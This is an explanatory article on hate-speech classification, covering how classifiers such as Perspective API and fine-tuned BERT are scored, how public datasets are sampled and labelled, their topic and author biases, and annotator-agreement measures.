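# Hate-speech datasets and why classifiers trained on them score better on benchmarks than on altered or real text

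## What a hate-speech classifier does and how it is scored

A hate-speech classifier is a program that takes the text of a post or comment and returns a number. The higher the number, the more the text resembles posts that people have labelled hateful. Social media companies, newspapers with comment sections and academic researchers use classifiers mostly because there is far too much text for people to read. Researchers took up automatic detection in the early 2010s, according to Yin and Zubiaga's survey of the field, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021). Keyword filters could deal with profanity but missed subtler expressions of hate, and human moderators and user reports could not keep pace with a large site.

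Nearly all of these classifiers learn from datasets, which here means public collections of labeled posts. They tend to score well on posts from the same dataset that were held back from training, but often score much worse on reworded or misspelled posts, posts from a different dataset, or ordinary platform traffic.

### From a post to a flag

The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and, on request, similar scores for attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and "identity attack". *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of research that relied on the service, reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's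 last day.

Turning a classifier's score into a flag requires a threshold, and text that scores above it is flagged. Talk, a comment system for news sites, used Perspective with a default threshold of 0.8. According to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a commenter whose text scored above that got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scored too high, the system kept it off the page and sent it to a moderator, who accepted or rejected it. In research, flags are usually just counted. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), for instance, counted a text as hateful when Perspective's identity-attack score passed 0.5, so a score of 0.65 would be flagged under that rule but not under Talk's default.

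Conversation AI, the project that built the models, describes the toxicity score as a measure of similarity to comments that people have called toxic. This reading is safer than treating a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that a comment is toxic. Talk showed moderators the score as a probability, but Hartmann and colleagues argue against that interpretation. The score does not measure how severe a comment is, what share of readers would object to it, or how common such comments are. Jigsaw normalised it on a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. The threshold is therefore a practical choice, and studies often give no reason for theirs.

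Perspective, like most classifiers of its generation, takes only the text as input, with no information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what.

### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

The word "hateful" has been standing in for three different things that classifiers look for.

Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Their protected groups are those defined by age, disability, gender identity, familial status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex or sexual orientation. An example, with GROUP standing for any such group, is "I hate GROUP and want them out of this town."

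Offensive language covers insults, profanity and threats that do not target anyone for belonging to a protected group. "That referee is a damn idiot" is an example.

Toxicity is broader and vaguer than hate speech. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of the discussion. "Nobody asked for your opinion, so stop posting" would probably qualify, although it contains no swear word and mentions no group.

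The categories overlap. The sentence about GROUP is toxic as well as hateful, and the one about the referee is likely toxic too, so a toxicity classifier used as a hate detector will flag both. The difference matters in practice because merely offensive text is much more common than hate speech. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues collected tweets containing terms from a list of supposed hate words and paid crowd workers to sort about 25,000 of them. The workers labeled only 5% as hate speech and 76% as offensive language. The boundary differs in other datasets, and *xList-Hate* (2026) links this variation to classifiers' poor transfer between datasets.

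### How a classifier learns

Davidson and colleagues built their classifier in the usual way for the time. They turned each tweet into a long list of features, mainly the words and short word sequences it contained, and fitted a logistic regression, a formula that gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up. All of such a model's information about words comes from the labelled tweets.

Pretraining changed that. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained a neural network on about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the word pieces in each passage, hid most of those, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another. This gives the network a general-purpose representation of English. A researcher can then use a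 fairly small labelled dataset to adapt it to a particular task, such as detecting hate speech.

The adaptation is fine-tuning, and for a hate-speech classifier it goes roughly like this. BERT converts a post into a vector c, a row of 768 numbers in the smaller version of the model. The researcher adds one output layer, a table of weights W with a row for each label. Multiplying the two gives a raw number per label, and a function called softmax rescales those numbers so that they are all positive and sum to 1:

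p = softmax(c Wᵀ)

The score is the value of p for "hateful". During fine-tuning, the researcher shows the network batches of labelled posts and, after each batch, adjusts the weights to reduce −log p(correct label). This penalty is near zero when the network gives the human label a probability near 1, and it grows quickly as that probability falls. With two labels, the new layer has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, but fine-tuning also adjusts all 110 million weights of the pretrained network. Devlin and colleagues report that, once the pretrained network exists, every result in their paper takes at most an hour on a single specialised Google chip called a TPU.

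A network of that size can memorise a good part of its training posts, so its score on them is little evidence of how well it will classify new ones. Researchers therefore divide a dataset into three parts before they start. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights, and the development set to make choices along the way, such as how long to train or which of several models to keep. They use the test set only at the end, and report the score on it in the paper. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the field's standard textbook, also describes cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part through the data so that every post is held out at some point.

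Röttger and colleagues give a typical case. They fine-tuned BERT on the Davidson tweets, merging "offensive" and "neither" into a single non-hateful label. They used 80% of the tweets for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing, with the same share of hateful tweets in each part. Only 5.8% of the 24,783 tweets, about 1,440, were hateful, so they gave these more weight in training. The test set therefore had only about 144 hateful tweets with which to measure how well the model detects hate.

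Test posts of this kind are in-distribution, which means they were collected and labelled by the same process as the training posts. If the collectors searched for certain words, those words will be common in both sets. If the annotators tended to label sexist remarks as not hateful, a classifier will score higher on the test set by doing the same. Yin and Zubiaga point out that using a held-out score to estimate future performance assumes that future posts will come from the same distribution.

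### The arithmetic of a score

Every test post falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are hateful posts that the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are hateful posts that it misses. False positives (FP) are acceptable posts that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are acceptable posts that it leaves alone. The usual metrics all come from these counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)
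- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- Macro F1 = the average of the F1 scores of all classes, each class counting equally

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. It stays close to the lower one, so high recall cannot make up for very low precision. Macro F1 is the average of this F1 and a second F1 computed with "not hateful" as the class to find.

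Suppose a test set has 10,000 posts, of which 500 are hateful. One classifier flags nothing. Another catches 350 of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 190 acceptable ones.

| | Flags nothing | Catches 350, wrongly flags 190 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0 | 350 |
| False negatives | 500 | 150 |
| False positives | 0 | 190 |
| True negatives | 9,500 | 9,310 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 96.6% |
| Precision | undefined | 65% |
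| Recall | 0% | 70% |
| F1 (hateful class) | 0 | 0.67 |
| Macro F1 | 0.49 | 0.83 |

The two classifiers have nearly the same accuracy, even though one of them is useless. Jurafsky and Martin give a similar example, a detector for tweets about a pie company that labels every tweet as unrelated and is still 99.99% accurate. Macro F1 separates the two classifiers clearly, but its scores are hard to interpret at first. Here, the classifier that flags nothing scores 0.49. The one that scores 0.83 still misses three in ten hateful posts, and a third of the posts it flags are not hateful.

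Published results show the same effects. Davidson and colleagues report an overall F1 of 0.90 for their best model, but its precision on the hate class is 0.44 and its recall is 0.61, for an F1 of about 0.51. The overall F1 can be that high only because it gives more weight to the larger classes. Macro F1, which weights all three classes equally, could not exceed 0.84 even if the model were perfect on the other two.

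The BERT model that Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned on the same tweets had a macro F1 of 70.8 on the held-out set (0.708 multiplied by 100, as in many papers). Only 5.8% of the tweets are hateful, so the F1 on the non-hateful class is necessarily high, and a macro average of 0.708 then implies an F1 of only roughly 0.4 to 0.5 on the hateful class.

The choice of metric still matters with newer models. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) compares successors of BERT with larger language models on several datasets. On one dataset, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b reaches an accuracy of 0.757 but a macro F1 of only 0.483. On another, made of posts from Gab and Reddit, it reaches an accuracy of 0.919 and a macro F1 of 0.912. Someone who saw only the accuracies would think the first dataset was somewhat harder and miss how badly the model does on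 at least one of its classes.

All of these numbers depend on the threshold. Suppose the operator of the second classifier in the table lowers it, so that the classifier catches 425 hateful posts but wrongly flags 900. Recall rises to 85%, precision drops to 32% and F1 falls to 0.47, though the model itself has not changed. Average precision does not depend on a single threshold. It is calculated by sorting the test posts from the highest score to the lowest, finding at each hateful post the share of posts so far that are hateful, and averaging those shares. If a list of five posts has hateful ones in places 1, 2 and 5, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/5, and the average precision is 0.87. The documentation for *average_precision_score*, a function in the software library scikit-learn, describes this as the mean of the precision at each threshold, weighted by how much recall that threshold adds.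 A perfect ranking scores 1. A random one scores about the share of hateful posts, which is 0.05 in the 10,000-post example, so an average precision of 0.4 there would be far better than chance, even though an F1 of 0.4 looks like a failure.

### Four departures from the training data

No metric can reveal a classifier's weakness unless some of the test posts trigger it. Researchers have looked for weaknesses by making the test posts differ from the training data in four ways.

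Researchers can test a classifier on another dataset, where different people gathered the posts and applied their own definition of hate. They can change the meaning of a sentence while keeping most of its words, as Röttger and colleagues do when they pair "I love GROUP" with "I hate GROUP", or a post that quotes abuse to condemn it with the abuse itself. They can also keep the meaning but misspell or rephrase the text, to see whether the classifier still flags a post it flagged before. And they can test on a random sample of what people post, without using search terms to raise the share of hate. *HateDay* (2024) does this with 240,000 tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022, across eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Hateful posts are usually much rarer in such a sample than in a research dataset, which lowers precision even if the classifier's error rates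 stay the same.

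## How the posts in public datasets are collected

Hate speech makes up a small part of what people post. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) examined 63 public datasets in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* and estimated that abuse probably makes up less than 1% of ordinary traffic, depending on the community. On Twitter, the share ranges from 0.1% to 3%, depending on the kind of abuse, according to *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018).

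Hateful posts are rare, so a team that labels posts at random spends most of its money on harmless ones. For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues paid about $5,000 to have three crowd workers label each of 9,667 tweets, or roughly 52 cents a tweet. At that price, if 1% of tweets are hateful, a random sample with 1,000 hateful tweets would cost about $52,000 to label. The team instead chose its tweets so that about 14% were hateful, which would reduce the cost of labeling a sample with 1,000 hateful tweets to under $4,000.

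Nearly every team narrows its search before labeling any posts. In the datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, an average of 36.7% of the posts are abusive. How a team narrows the search determines which kinds of hate end up in the dataset.

### Keyword search

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets and found that 73 used keyword search, more than any other method. To collect posts this way, a team lists words or hashtags, searches the platform for posts that contain them, and labels some or all of the results.

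The search terms need not be slurs. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, first searched manually for common slurs and terms about minorities, and noted which other terms kept appearing in the hateful tweets. Their final 17 queries included slurs, but also "immigrant", "notallmen" and "MKR", the hashtag of the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. Over two months they retrieved 136,052 tweets and labelled 16,914 of them.

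A team can also test its queries before collecting the full dataset. For the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), described in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) tried nine queries on 300 tweets. They wanted about 30% of the final dataset to be offensive, so they dropped queries such as "they are", for which only 5.9% of tweets were offensive. They kept "he is", despite its share of 15%, because a dataset with "she is" and no male counterpart would have had a gender bias. In the full collection, Twitter's own marker for unsafe tweets gave the highest share of offensive tweets, at 58.9%. Political queries such as "gun control" and "liberals" gave between 23% and 38%, and the team took half of the dataset from them.

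One advantage of keyword search, besides its low cost, is that it also returns harmless posts containing the search terms. A classifier needs these posts to learn that a word alone does not make a post hateful. Waseem and Hovy give this as a reason for their design.

The main weakness of keyword search is that it misses any hateful post without a listed word, including posts that misspell one. It can also be imprecise. Davidson and colleagues took their terms from Hatebase, a list that internet users had compiled, which included "bird" and "charlie", words people rarely use hatefully. They concluded that a shorter, more precise list would be better. Vidgen and Derczynski add that researchers seldom know how common their keywords are on the platform as a whole, so they cannot tell how much the search has skewed the sample.

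### Known accounts and communities

Another approach is to collect posts from sources where hate speech is likely. Wang and colleagues count 26 datasets built from posts sent to particular accounts, pages or forums, and 25 built from the posts of particular users. Many teams combine methods. Davidson and colleagues first used the Hatebase terms to find 33,458 Twitter users, then drew their keyword sample from those users' timelines, which held 85.4 million tweets.

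Collecting posts from chosen people can bring in hate that no word list would catch, but it also brings in everything else those people have in common. Vidgen and Derczynski warn that researchers have collected more from far-right communities than from far-left ones, so most classifiers partly learn a right-wing style of writing. A short collection period has a similar effect if one event dominated conversation at the time.

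Large platforms tend to take down direct threats and other overt abuse, so these posts may be gone before researchers collect data. Vidgen and Derczynski note that most illegal content has already been removed from the public sources researchers use.

### Random samples with likely abuse added

A compromise is to start with a random sample and add posts from a source rich in abuse. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) did this in *Ex Machina*, which drew on 63 million comments posted from 2004 to 2015 on the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles and each other. Crowd workers found personal attacks in about 340 (0.9%) of 37,611 randomly sampled comments. The team then added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. About 13,200 (16.9%) of the added comments were attacks.

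Attacks make up 11.7% of the combined set, which is enough to train on, but about 97% of them come from the added comments. Vidgen and Derczynski cite a finding that 82% of personal attacks on Wikipedia editors go unaddressed, yet attacks by people who were never blocked can appear only among the 340 or so attacks from the random sample.

Founta and colleagues instead supplemented a random sample with tweets chosen for their content. They collected 32 million tweets over eleven days in March and April 2017 from Twitter's public stream, which supplied 1% of all traffic. After removing spam, retweets, and tweets with little text or in other languages, they drew about 70,000 at random. They then added 10,000 that a sentiment-analysis program rated strongly negative (below −0.7) and that contained at least one word from two lists of offensive terms.

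To measure the effect of the addition, they compared 10,000 random tweets with the 10,000 added tweets. Abusive and hateful labels made up almost half of the annotations on these 20,000 tweets, but only about 4 percentage points of that came from the random tweets.

The added tweets all contain a listed word, so hate in polite language can enter this dataset only through the random part. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) measured how much of the abuse in six datasets is explicit, which they defined as containing a word from their own lexicon of abusive terms. The share was 75.9% for Founta's dataset and 76.9% for an extended version of the Wikipedia one, but only 44.4% for Waseem and Hovy's and 32.7% for a dataset from Facebook pages on topics that attract abuse. Wiegand and colleagues leave open whether explicit abuse dominates social media or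 annotators notice it more easily. The rule for adding tweets must account for some of the difference in Founta's dataset.

A boosted sample can still be used to estimate how common abuse is if the researchers record each post's chance of being selected. In *A large-scale crowdsourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (2019), the researchers oversampled tweets that automatic tools had marked as abusive or negative. They then weighted each labelled tweet by one divided by its chance of selection to restore the original proportions.

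Suppose a tool flags 500 out of 10,000 random posts. Researchers label 250 of these and 250 of the other 9,500, so each labelled post stands for 2 posts in the first group and for 38 in the second. If they find 100 abusive posts in the first group and 2 in the second, their estimate is

100 × 2 + 2 × 38 = 276 abusive posts out of 10,000, or 2.8%

even though 20% of the posts they labelled are abusive. The price is noise. Two posts account for more than a quarter of the estimate, and one more or one fewer would change it noticeably.

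### Pooled retrieval

Rahman and colleagues, who presented their paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, wanted to avoid word lists altogether. They borrowed a method from research on search engines, where it is also too expensive to judge every document. Evaluators there run several different search systems and judge only documents that at least one of them rates highly. Rahman and colleagues adapted this pooling to tweets in five steps:

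1. Collect a large random sample of tweets, with no keyword filter.
2. Train five kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to BERT, on each of five earlier datasets.
3. Use all of the resulting models to score every tweet in the sample.
4. Put a tweet in the pool if at least one model scores it above a threshold *t*.
5. Draw tweets at random from the pool until the labelling budget runs out.

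When the team took only the highest-scoring tweets instead of drawing at random in the last step, it found less varied hate. Lowering the score threshold increases variety but reduces the share of hateful tweets.

Of the 4,999 tweets in the final round, 14.1% were hateful. To measure how much of this hate a word list would have missed, the team defined

relative coverage = 100 × (N − N_w) / N_w

where N is the number of hateful posts and N_w is the number of those that contain a known hate word. The pooled dataset scores 14.6%, which means that about one in eight of its hateful tweets has no listed word. Founta's dataset scores 10.4%.

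Rahman and colleagues assign four keyword datasets a coverage of 0%, reasoning that a search for hate words can return only posts with hate words. This figure seems doubtful for Waseem and Hovy's dataset, because their queries included the hashtag of a cooking show, and Wiegand and colleagues found abusive words in fewer than half of its abusive tweets, though with a different lexicon. The comparison with Founta's dataset is more informative, and the gain from pooling in that comparison is modest.

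Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that pooling can also miss the same kinds of hate as the earlier datasets, because a kind that none of the models detects will not reach the pool. When the team trained BERT on the new dataset, it detected only 4 of the 15 hateful test tweets that had no listed word. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that such models are weakest at finding the posts that pooling is supposed to add.

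The paper also tests active learning, which needs no earlier datasets. Researchers train a classifier on a few labelled posts, label the posts it scores as most likely to be hateful, retrain it, and repeat. In a simulation that began with five hateful and five harmless tweets, this method found about 80% of the hateful tweets with half the labels. But the simulation used only tweets that pooling had already selected, so it does not show how well the method would work on a random sample.

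### Text written for the dataset

Four of the 63 datasets in Vidgen and Derczynski's review are synthetic, meaning that their posts were created for the dataset instead of collected. For three of them, experts in countering hate speech wrote the hateful posts. For the fourth, schoolchildren played assigned roles in a cyberbullying scenario.

Language models greatly reduce the work this takes. For *ToxiGen* (2022), Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 short lists of sentences, each about one of 13 minority groups, and the model added similar sentences. Each list was either hateful or neutral, and the new sentences were mostly of the same kind. The dataset has about 274,000 generated sentences, nearly all without slurs or swear words.

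A dataset generated by a language model can have as many hateful and harmless sentences about each group as its makers want, and Vidgen and Derczynski point out that synthetic text is also easier to share. But the sentences lack the misspellings, in-jokes and references to current events found in real posts. Their variety depends on the prompts and on what the model has learned, so a group missing from the prompts will be largely missing from the data. People can also write posts specifically to fool a classifier, which is a method for making classifiers more robust.

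### The most used datasets

Three other datasets are commonly used. The first is an extended version of the Wikipedia comments, which Jigsaw used for a public competition on the website Kaggle. Civil Comments is an archive of about 2 million comments from independent English-language news sites (*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, 2023). *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a test set with labels for references to identity groups. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2021) contains posts from Twitter and from Gab, a platform with little moderation, and marks the words that led annotators to their decisions.

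| Dataset | Source and years | Size | Classes | Share hateful | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter, published 2016 | 16,914 | Racist, sexist, neither | 32% racist or sexist | 17 search terms |
| Davidson | Twitter, published 2017 | 24,783 | Hate speech, offensive, neither | 5.8% | Hatebase terms in the timelines of selected users |
| Founta | Twitter, 2017 | 80,000 in the paper, 99,996 as released | Hateful, abusive, spam, normal | 5.0% | Random, plus negative tweets with offensive words |
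| OLID | Twitter, published 2019 | 14,100 | Offensive or not, then type and target | 33% offensive, 8% aimed at a group | Search terms, half of them political |
| Jigsaw Wikipedia | Editors' discussions, 2004–2015 | 115,737, later 312,737 | Personal attack or not in the first version | 11.7% attacks, later 9.6% abusive | Random, plus comments by blocked users |
| Civil Comments | News sites, 2015–2017 | About 2 million | Toxicity, with identity references for 448,000 | About 8% toxic | Archive of a comment platform |
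| HateXplain | Twitter and Gab, published 2021 | 20,148 | Hateful, offensive, normal | About 30% | Hate-term list |
| ToxiGen | GPT-3, published 2022 | About 274,000 | Toxic, benign | About half, by design | Machine-generated |

The shares for Davidson and Founta come from Röttger and colleagues' counts of the released files. The shares in the column measure different things, since personal attacks and toxic comments need not be hate speech. OLID's closest figure to a share of hate speech is the 8%, but the groups it covers include political parties.

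Even where definitions are similar, the share of hateful posts in a dataset is a poor measure of how common hate is on the platform. The share in Waseem and Hovy's dataset is over five times that in Davidson's, though both datasets come from Twitter. The difference comes from the queries and the labelling rules.

### Topic bias and author bias

Because Waseem and Hovy documented their collection so carefully, other researchers have been able to trace its side effects. Wiegand and colleagues looked for topic bias, which arises when a subject is much more common in the hateful posts of a dataset than in its harmless ones. They ranked words by pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

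PMI(word, abusive) = log [ P(word and abusive) / (P(word) × P(abusive)) ]

The fraction compares how often the word appears in abusive posts with how often it would if the word and abuse were unrelated. Suppose 32% of all posts are abusive, and 96 of the 100 posts containing a word are abusive. The fraction is then 0.96 / 0.32 = 3, so the word is three times as common in abusive posts as chance would predict. A PMI of zero means the word gives no information about the label.

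In Founta's dataset, the ten words most strongly associated with abusive tweets, as measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI), are swear words, insults and slurs. In Waseem and Hovy's, the top four are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". Many of its sexist tweets complain about women as football commentators, and the dataset contains few ordinary tweets about football to balance them. The search queries show a similar bias. "WomenAgainstFeminism" is associated with abusive tweets, while "gamergate", the name of a harassment campaign in video gaming, is associated with harmless ones.

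Other datasets have the same problem. In an early dataset by Warner and Hirschberg, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of one religious group are in abusive posts. "Hollywood" is also among the words most predictive of abuse in that dataset, because of a conspiracy theory about the group. In the Facebook dataset, common Arabic personal names correlate strongly with abuse.

Author bias is even more extreme. Wiegand and colleagues found that one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, and that two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. Some later papers give other figures; Rahman and colleagues, for example, cite a different analysis that attributes 96% of the racist tweets to one user and 44% of the sexist tweets to another. Waseem and Hovy had already reported that 1,972 racist tweets came from only nine users.

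With so few authors, a classifier cannot separate what makes a tweet racist from what makes it typical of one person, such as a favourite phrase or a recurring complaint. If the test set also contains that person's tweets, recognising who wrote them raises the score.

Author bias is fairly easy to avoid. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author, and a broad random sample has much the same effect. The pooled dataset has tweets from 9,534 users, only seven of whom contributed more than two tweets. Topic bias is harder to remove, because choosing search terms or communities partly determines the topics.

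### Platforms, languages and targets

The field relies heavily on one platform, which makes the biases of single datasets matter more. Of the 135 datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey, 70 draw on Twitter, now X, compared with 15 that draw on Facebook, 13 on news comment sections, 11 on YouTube and 10 on Reddit. X is used more often even though Facebook has about 3 billion users and X about 611 million, according to *HATEPRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025). That paper also found X in more than half of 38 papers that introduce datasets. Its sample favoured widely cited papers and so was not random, but the agreement between the two surveys supports the finding.

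Vidgen and Derczynski attribute Twitter's popularity as a source of datasets mainly to its convenient interface for downloading posts. They doubt that what a classifier learns from tweets will carry over to other sites, because tweets are short, Twitter's users are younger and wealthier than the general population, and platforms differ in what they tolerate.

Rizwan and colleagues also asked how well datasets match the rules that platforms and governments enforce. Of the 38 papers, only 66% clearly define hate speech, 16% compare their definition with national law, and three refer to the rules of the platform that the posts came from. A dataset can be useful for research without following any law, but a high score on such a dataset is weak evidence that a classifier will find the posts that break a company's own rules.

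English is also the most common language, appearing in 25 of the 63 datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed. Arabic appears in six, Italian in five, and Russian and Farsi in none. Five years later, Wang and colleagues found 36 languages, but English was still far ahead, and even the datasets that mixed languages usually included it. Researchers disagree about whether its lead is shrinking. Tonneau and colleagues reviewed 75 datasets in 2024 and found that it was, although the United States and Britain remained over-represented. Wang and colleagues saw no decline and suggest that different search methods may explain the disagreement. They searched for recent papers using English keywords, which may have favoured English datasets.

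In a 2024 review of 492 datasets, summarised by Wang and colleagues, Yu and colleagues found mismatches between the groups a dataset is meant to cover, the groups its design actually covers, and the groups detected as targets. For example, Waseem and Hovy's criteria refer to attacks on minorities in general, and they searched for terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. But many of the tweets labelled racist in their dataset are about Islam and Judaism, and "islam" and "muslims" are the two most frequent words in that class. A classifier trained on this dataset will have seen few examples of racism against other groups.

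Davidson and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their classifier was fairly good at detecting anti-black racism and homophobia, which were common in their dataset, but less reliable on rarer kinds of hate, such as a call to deport Chinese people.

### Datasets that decay

A dataset released without the text of its posts can shrink over time. Waseem and Hovy released only the ID number and label of each tweet, so anyone who wanted the text had to download it from Twitter. Wang and colleagues explain that this practice protects privacy, because a post that its author deletes also disappears from future copies of the dataset. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an estimate that one dataset of counter speech lost more than 60% of its content within 12 months.

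The losses are not random, because platforms remove abusive posts more often than harmless ones. Vidgen and Derczynski expect platforms to remove the most overt abuse first. Later copies would then have a smaller share of hate, and the remaining hate would be subtler. A team that downloads the data late therefore gets fewer training examples and a different test from a team that downloaded it early.

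Files with the full text avoid this problem, but they also exist in different versions. Founta and colleagues describe 80,000 tweets in their paper and added another 20,000 after publication. Rahman and colleagues removed about 8,000 duplicates from the larger file, which left 91,951 tweets. Wiegand and colleagues list the same dataset as having 59,357 tweets. Wiegand and colleagues' copy of Waseem and Hovy's dataset has 16,165 tweets, fewer than the original, but about 350 more abusive ones, so deleted tweets cannot be the only difference. Two papers that name the same dataset may therefore have tested their classifiers on different posts.

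## How the posts are labelled

After collecting posts, a team has to decide which are hateful. Usually several people read each post and answer questions about it, following written guidelines. The team then uses these answers as labels for both training and testing a classifier.

### From a guideline to a label

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) document the labelling process in unusual detail. They wanted to train classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. An invented example of a hostile comment is "GROUP get the flats and we get the bill", where GROUP stands for a word for immigrants.

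Their guideline has two yes/no questions. The first is whether the comment refers to immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or immigration policy. The second is whether it portrays these groups negatively, through hostility, stereotypes, talk of deportation, or blame for social or economic problems. A comment counts as anti-immigrant only if both answers are yes. The team had first tried a single overall question, but the annotators hardly agreed. The invented comment clearly refers to immigrants, but annotators would have to judge whether it blames them or complains about housing policy.

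The team recruited eight proficient German speakers through Prolific, a website for paid studies, tested them on 50 comments and kept six. All six then labelled 200 more comments as a pilot. In the main round, three people labelled each of 950 comments, and one person labelled each of another 3,800. The whole job cost $416, at £9 an hour plus fees. Annotators saw the text of each comment but not the video it responded to.

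If two of three annotators think the invented comment blames immigrants, the majority vote makes it anti-immigrant, and the final label does not include the third opinion. The team used the 1,200 comments with several judgements for development and testing, and the 3,800 with one judgement for training. To check the labels, an expert relabelled 120 of the 1,200 without seeing the earlier answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the annotators were unanimous.

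Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 78 have no information on who the annotators were, and 69 have no clear account of quality checks. To settle disagreements between annotators, 48 teams take a simple majority, 27 bring in further annotators and eight hold meetings. Nine discard the disputed posts, which probably leaves a test set that is easier to classify than real traffic.

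### Conflicting definitions

Laws on hate speech often focus on incitement to violence or crime and give less weight to milder forms, such as calls to exclude a group, according to *xList-Hate*. Researchers differ on which groups count as protected. Wang and colleagues found that 23 of their 135 datasets have no stated definition, 71 reuse an earlier one and 41 have their own.

The choice of definition can reverse a label. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) quotes two influential definitions. Warner and Hirschberg's covers abusive speech aimed at group characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion. Waseem and Hovy's is a list of criteria, one of which is the use of a sexist or racial slur. Read literally, that criterion makes the sentence "He called my sister a SLUR and the driver did nothing" hateful, while Warner and Hirschberg's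 definition does not.

Datasets also differ in the labels annotators can give. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 34 datasets have a yes/no label, and 24 make annotators choose one of several exclusive categories, such as hate speech, offensive and neither in Davidson's dataset. Another 54 arrange their labels in a hierarchy, usually starting with a yes/no question and then asking about the type or target of the abuse. Only four let annotators give a post several labels from a flat list. With exclusive categories, an annotator has to pick one even when a post attacks someone for both sex and religion.

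Researchers who combine datasets often merge categories, which can change the task considerably. Founta's released file has 4,965 tweets labelled hateful and 27,150 labelled abusive. Merging the two raises the share of tweets to detect from 5% to 32%.

### Measuring agreement

Like accuracy, the percentage of posts on which annotators agree can be high when hate is rare, even if they often disagree about which posts are hateful. Suppose two annotators label 100 posts and each marks ten as hateful, but only five of those are the same posts. They agree on 90 of the 100 posts, but on only five of the 15 that at least one of them marked as hateful.

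| | B: hateful | B: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 5 | 5 |
| A: not hateful | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 posts. But if each had marked ten posts at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With P_o for the observed agreement and P_e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

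A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each annotator had marked 50 posts as hateful and they had again agreed on 90, P_e would be 0.5 and kappa 0.80. Kappas from datasets with different shares of hate are therefore hard to compare.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments*, a 2021 dataset paper, gives its general form as

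α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, D_o is 0.10. The annotators gave 200 labels, 20 of them "hateful", so two labels picked at random differ with probability 2 × (20/200) × (180/199) = 0.181. Alpha is then 1 − 0.10/0.181 = 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is flexibility. As *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains, alpha works with any number of annotators, with missing answers and with ordered scales, where a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

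*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) gives Krippendorff's cut-offs for alpha as 0.80 for reliable data and 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Hate-speech labels often fall far below both. Hakimi and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 in their pilot and 0.43 in the main round, even after their qualification test. Their annotators agreed more on whether a comment was about immigration (0.57 to 0.59) than on whether it was negative (0.43 to 0.49).

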